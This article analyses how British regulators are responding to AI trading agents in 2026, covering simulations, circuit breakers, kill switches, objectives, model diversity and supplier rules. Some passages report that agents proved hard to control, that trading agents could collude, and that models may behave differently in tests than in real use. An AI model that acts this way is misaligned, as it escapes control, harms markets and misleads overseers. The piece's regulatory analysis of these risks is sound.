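In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. The committee wanted the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run stress tests designed for AI. It also wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud companies under financial regulators' oversight by the end of the year.

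Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation on 1 April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, listed surveys, expert groups and scenario exercises. She also disclosed that the Bank was working with foreign partners on simulations of AI trading agents to find out when they herd and worsen a crisis.

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, gave its view the same day. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that posed systemic risk. But the committee thought the risk was likely to grow, perhaps quickly, and asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

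On 30 June, Breeden (2026) went further in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Portugal, asking whether markets need safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could restrict or halt all trading when malfunctioning AI causes a crash. By October the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance, according to the title of Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

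The Bank and the FCA also published a survey that month. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the firms and the questions had changed. Of the 105 firms that answered in detail, 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that act within set limits and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Only 2%, or about two firms, gave agents broad autonomy.

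In November the Financial Policy Committee still judged, as it had in the spring, that the use of agents in systemically important work was limited, Business Quarter reports, but it had become more worried about the technology. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for that month refers to recent incidents in which people struggled to control single agents and groups of agents. The members considered cyberattacks and technical failures the most pressing dangers, rather than trading.

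One member, Jonathan Hall, has put more weight on trading. In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, but named herding as a possible one, as the journalist Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. A year later he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers that markets need, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

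### What the simulations can settle

The Bank, the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) are building an artificial market in which language models manage portfolios, as the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) explains. The three institutions will compare the models with simpler managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the models' decisions more or less alike. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June, and the Bank was still working on it in November.

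The project may fill a gap left by the earlier experiments, which did not test whether language models become more alike under stress. BIS's project summary, *Project Logos*, lists amplification "under stress and uncertainty" among the topics to examine, along with ways of changing the agents' behaviour.

In the letter, Breeden treats correlated behaviour and herding as one problem, but they need different remedies. The usefulness of the simulations will therefore depend largely on whether the researchers vary how much of one another's trading the simulated managers can see.

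The project tests how models divide money among investments, which is slower than trading by the second, so its results may apply more to crowded positions, like those of August 2007, than to a flash crash. Because it compares the models with fixed rules, it cannot establish whether language models herd more than human managers do.

### Trading halts and the rush to sell first

A trading halt gives people time to check their data and find buyers, and it interrupts programs that are reacting to one another, as the five-second pause may have done in 2010. Members of an expert group that advises the Bank and the FCA have suggested that agents may act too fast for circuit breakers and kill switches, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). That worry applies mainly to controls that need a person to act. An automatic halt runs on the exchange's own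 computers, and no agent can trade on that exchange once the halt has started.

One problem with trading halts is that investors know when one is coming. China's exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. If an index of 300 large companies moved 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7%, the market closed for the day. On Monday 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index was down 5% shortly after 1 p.m. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about six minutes. On Thursday the index fell 5% in the first 15 minutes, and after the pause the fall reached 7% in about two minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

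To see why investors hurry, take one who wants to sell after the first pause. If she sells gradually over the afternoon, she gets a price 0.2% better than if she sells at once. But if the market closes before she starts, she expects to get 3% less the next morning. With *p* as the chance of a closure, waiting pays only if

(1 − *p*) × 0.2% > *p* × 3%

which means that *p* must be below about 6%. With only two percentage points left before the closure, the chance was surely much higher, and everyone who hurried raised it for the rest. This is strategic complementarity, as in a bank run. The economists Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing later showed in a mathematical model that a circuit breaker can make a market more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold.

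There were other reasons for Chinese shares to fall that week, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Shares rose the day after the regulator dropped the rule but lost more than a fifth of their value over the month. The rush to sell therefore explains the last two percentage points of each fall better than it explains the first five.

American exchanges leave more room between their thresholds. They pause trading when the S&P 500 is down 7% and again at 13%, and they close at 20%. In March 2020 the index reached the first threshold on four days but never the second. The two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much, but a wide gap gives investors less reason to fear being locked in. Trading agents could make a narrow gap more dangerous, because they can continuously recalculate the chance of a closure and act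 on it at once.

Britain would have to decide which markets a market-wide halt should cover. The London Stock Exchange pauses trading in individual shares, but the country has no equivalent of the American rule. The Bank often worries most about the market for gilts (British government bonds), which dealers trade directly with their customers, so no single exchange could stop the trading. A halt triggered by a fall in a share index would also not have taken effect on 7 and 8 August 2007, when market-neutral funds lost heavily while the index rose.

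### Switching off the agents

A kill switch is meant for agents that malfunction. EU rules that Britain kept after Brexit already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. Such a switch would have helped Knight Capital in 2012, when the problem was a single firm's faulty program. The new idea in Breeden's speech is a control that covers the whole market.

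Switching off every agent removes buyers as well as sellers. Suppose 25 firms are each ready to buy £10 million of a bond near its current price, and 20 of them use agents to do it. If the authorities switch off the agents, the amount these firms will buy drops from £250 million to £50 million. A pension fund that needs to sell £100 million could have done so easily before the switch-off, but now its sale pushes the price down sharply. Firms also use programs to offset their risks from minute to minute, and switching these off leaves firms with positions that their staff may not understand.

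The damage can spread beyond trading. Members of the expert group gave the example of a kill switch that shuts off a system but also delays payments across the financial system. Businesses that aren't paid may then fail to pay others, even though nothing was wrong with their own AI. The longer firms rely on a system, the fewer people they employ who can do the work by hand, so a kill switch becomes less practical as agents become more important.

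A partial shutdown would do less harm. The authorities could block agents from taking new positions while still letting them offset risks and sell what they hold. But if the agents all hold the same bond, they could still sell it at the same time. Firms could also agree in advance which services must continue and practise running them without the agents. These exercises would be expensive but would reveal dependence on the agents before a crisis.

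A switch that stops only certain agents has to identify them first. Business Quarter reports that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Without such records, an official would have to stop every agent in order to stop one faulty model.

### Changing what agents aim for

Breeden has also suggested that agents' objectives could include public policy goals. This addresses the damage each seller does to others, which a profit-maximising agent ignores.

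Suppose ten funds own the same bonds. By selling early, a fund saves £2 million, but it lowers the price and costs each of the other nine £0.5 million, or £4.5 million in total. If all ten sell, each saves £2 million and loses £4.5 million because of the others, so they all end up £2.5 million worse off. Now let every agent count other funds' losses at half their value:

£2 million − 0.5 × £4.5 million = −£0.25 million

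Selling now looks like a bad decision, and all ten keep their bonds.

A fund that adopts this objective alone gives up £2 million and still suffers from the other nine funds' sales. Its clients would have good reason to leave, and its managers have a legal duty to those clients. The change would therefore have to be compulsory for competing funds, including foreign ones that trade in the same market.

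Supervisors would also have to check that the agents follow the objective. A language model has no single formula to inspect, and small changes in wording altered models' decisions in several of the experiments on trading and committees. Breeden notes evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. Even a good objective would not correct errors of judgement. In the mutual fund game, for example, the trial-and-error investors left sound funds even though leaving lowered their own profits.

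### How much variety would help

Using different models reduces shared errors, but a little variety may be worse than none. The table again uses the example of ten banks that each make a certain error 5% of the time, on the assumption that different models err independently.

| How the ten banks share models | Chance that three or more err | Chance that all ten err |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all | 5% | 5% |
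| Two models, five banks each | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| Five models, two banks each | 2.3% | about 1 in 3 million |
| Ten models | 1.2% | about 1 in 10 trillion |

If ten banks are split evenly between two models, either model can fail, and each failure takes down five banks. If the system can survive five bank failures but not ten, having a second model makes it much safer. If it can survive only two, the second model nearly doubles the risk. A rule on model variety would need to specify how many bank failures the system can absorb, and nobody knows that number with much confidence.

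The table also overstates how independent the models are. In the prediction-market experiment, language models from different developers tended to fail on the same questions. The Bank's expert group said that firms with different models can still suffer the same operational failures, because the models share dependencies and can be open to the same attacks. A supervisor would do better to measure how similarly the models act than to count suppliers.

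### More capital and more cash

Capital and cash reserves protect against losses whatever the cause, so regulators don't need to predict how AI will fail. Both also limit forced sales like those of August 2007.

In September 2022 the prices of UK government bonds (gilts) fell so fast that liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which pension schemes use to match their future payments, had to sell gilts to meet demands for cash. Their sales lowered prices further until the Bank began buying gilts. Regulators then required the funds to hold enough liquid assets to survive a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points. When war in the Middle East unsettled markets in early 2026, ten-year gilt yields rose by 0.74 points and the funds coped well. This is encouraging, but the rise was less than a third of what the funds are required to withstand.

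Hedge funds amplified the rise in yields that spring. They reduced their net borrowing against gilts by £19 billion, or 21%, as some of them abandoned positions they shared. They still owed £74 billion, and a few firms with similar strategies accounted for much of it. This correlated behaviour did not require AI agents, and higher capital requirements for banks would restrain it only indirectly, by affecting how much banks are willing to lend to the funds.

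In November the Financial Policy Committee completed a review that will soon lower major British banks' requirements for their best-quality capital by about 0.5% of their risk-weighted assets. For a bank with £300 billion of such assets, that is £1.5 billion. The members argue that the system will stay resilient and that much larger cuts would endanger it. Their reasons concern lending and growth, but the change leaves banks with slightly less capital to absorb losses at a time when the members also expect AI to bring more frequent disruption. Even a large amount of capital would not help customers whose bank cannot make payments because its supplier is down.

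### Rules for critical suppliers

British regulators have had rules for this last problem since November 2024, but the rules apply only to companies the Treasury has designated as critical third parties. A designated supplier must report serious incidents, test how it would cope with severe disruption and give regulators information. Regulators would then be able to see dependencies that no single bank can.

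Breeden wrote in April that the Treasury had not designated anyone and was still gathering evidence. In November the Financial Policy Committee pointed to recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft, and again stressed the need to start using the system. The EU has moved faster, and in November 2025 its regulators named 19 critical technology companies under a similar law, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The list did not include specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

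Starting with the cloud may make sense because dependence is greatest there, but a model can get worse at judging loans even when the cloud service it runs on works perfectly. The Bank's expert group discussed how little control firms have over updates, which suppliers often make at short notice. Requiring a designated AI developer to announce changes and let banks test them first could prevent some shared errors, though it would also delay security fixes. No British rule could have stopped the American order of June 2026 that cut off two of Anthropic's models, so banks would still need a replacement.

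### Do the existing rules suffice?

Many of the people who would have to follow or enforce new rules do not want them yet. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that banks and insurers supported the Bank's current approach, which sets general principles and applies them to any technology. These firms have an interest in avoiding extra costs. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told MPs in October 2026 that he was not asking for new powers over AI and would first use the ones he had. But the FCA plans to apply its rules on reporting major incidents to serious AI failures and near misses.

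Some members of the Bank's expert group questioned whether AI creates new dangers, since algorithms have traded for decades. Others replied that an AI system may respond differently to the same situation, and that firms could use it on a much larger scale. The sceptics are right that the crashes of 1987 and 2010 happened without AI, but those crashes led to new market-wide rules, so they are a poor argument for leaving the rules unchanged.

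In April, Breeden defended the existing approach, though she said it was under review. Her position had shifted by June, when she said that the rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person could not realistically approve everything an agent does. If she is right, rules that depend on human approval will fail first for the tasks where agents are most useful.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, has concentrated on how individual firms behave. In June it consulted on sound practices for adopting AI, which now number 12 and include management oversight, testing and incident handling. These could prevent another failure like Knight Capital's, but ten banks could follow all 12 and still choose the same model.

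The International Monetary Fund focused more on markets in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024. It advised authorities to review their circuit breakers and rules on how much cash traders must put up, and to collect more information from hedge funds and similar firms. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, writing as scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, proposed a broader package. They would adjust capital and liquidity requirements, circuit breakers and central bank lending, and make suppliers and users of AI bear some of the losses they cause. The Board has not adopted all of their advice as policy.

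Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned about deposits in November 2026. None of the controls on trading would stop agents from moving customers' money to another bank within minutes. Longer notice periods would slow withdrawals but make them less convenient for depositors. Larger cash reserves would help the bank survive withdrawals, but borrowers would probably pay more.
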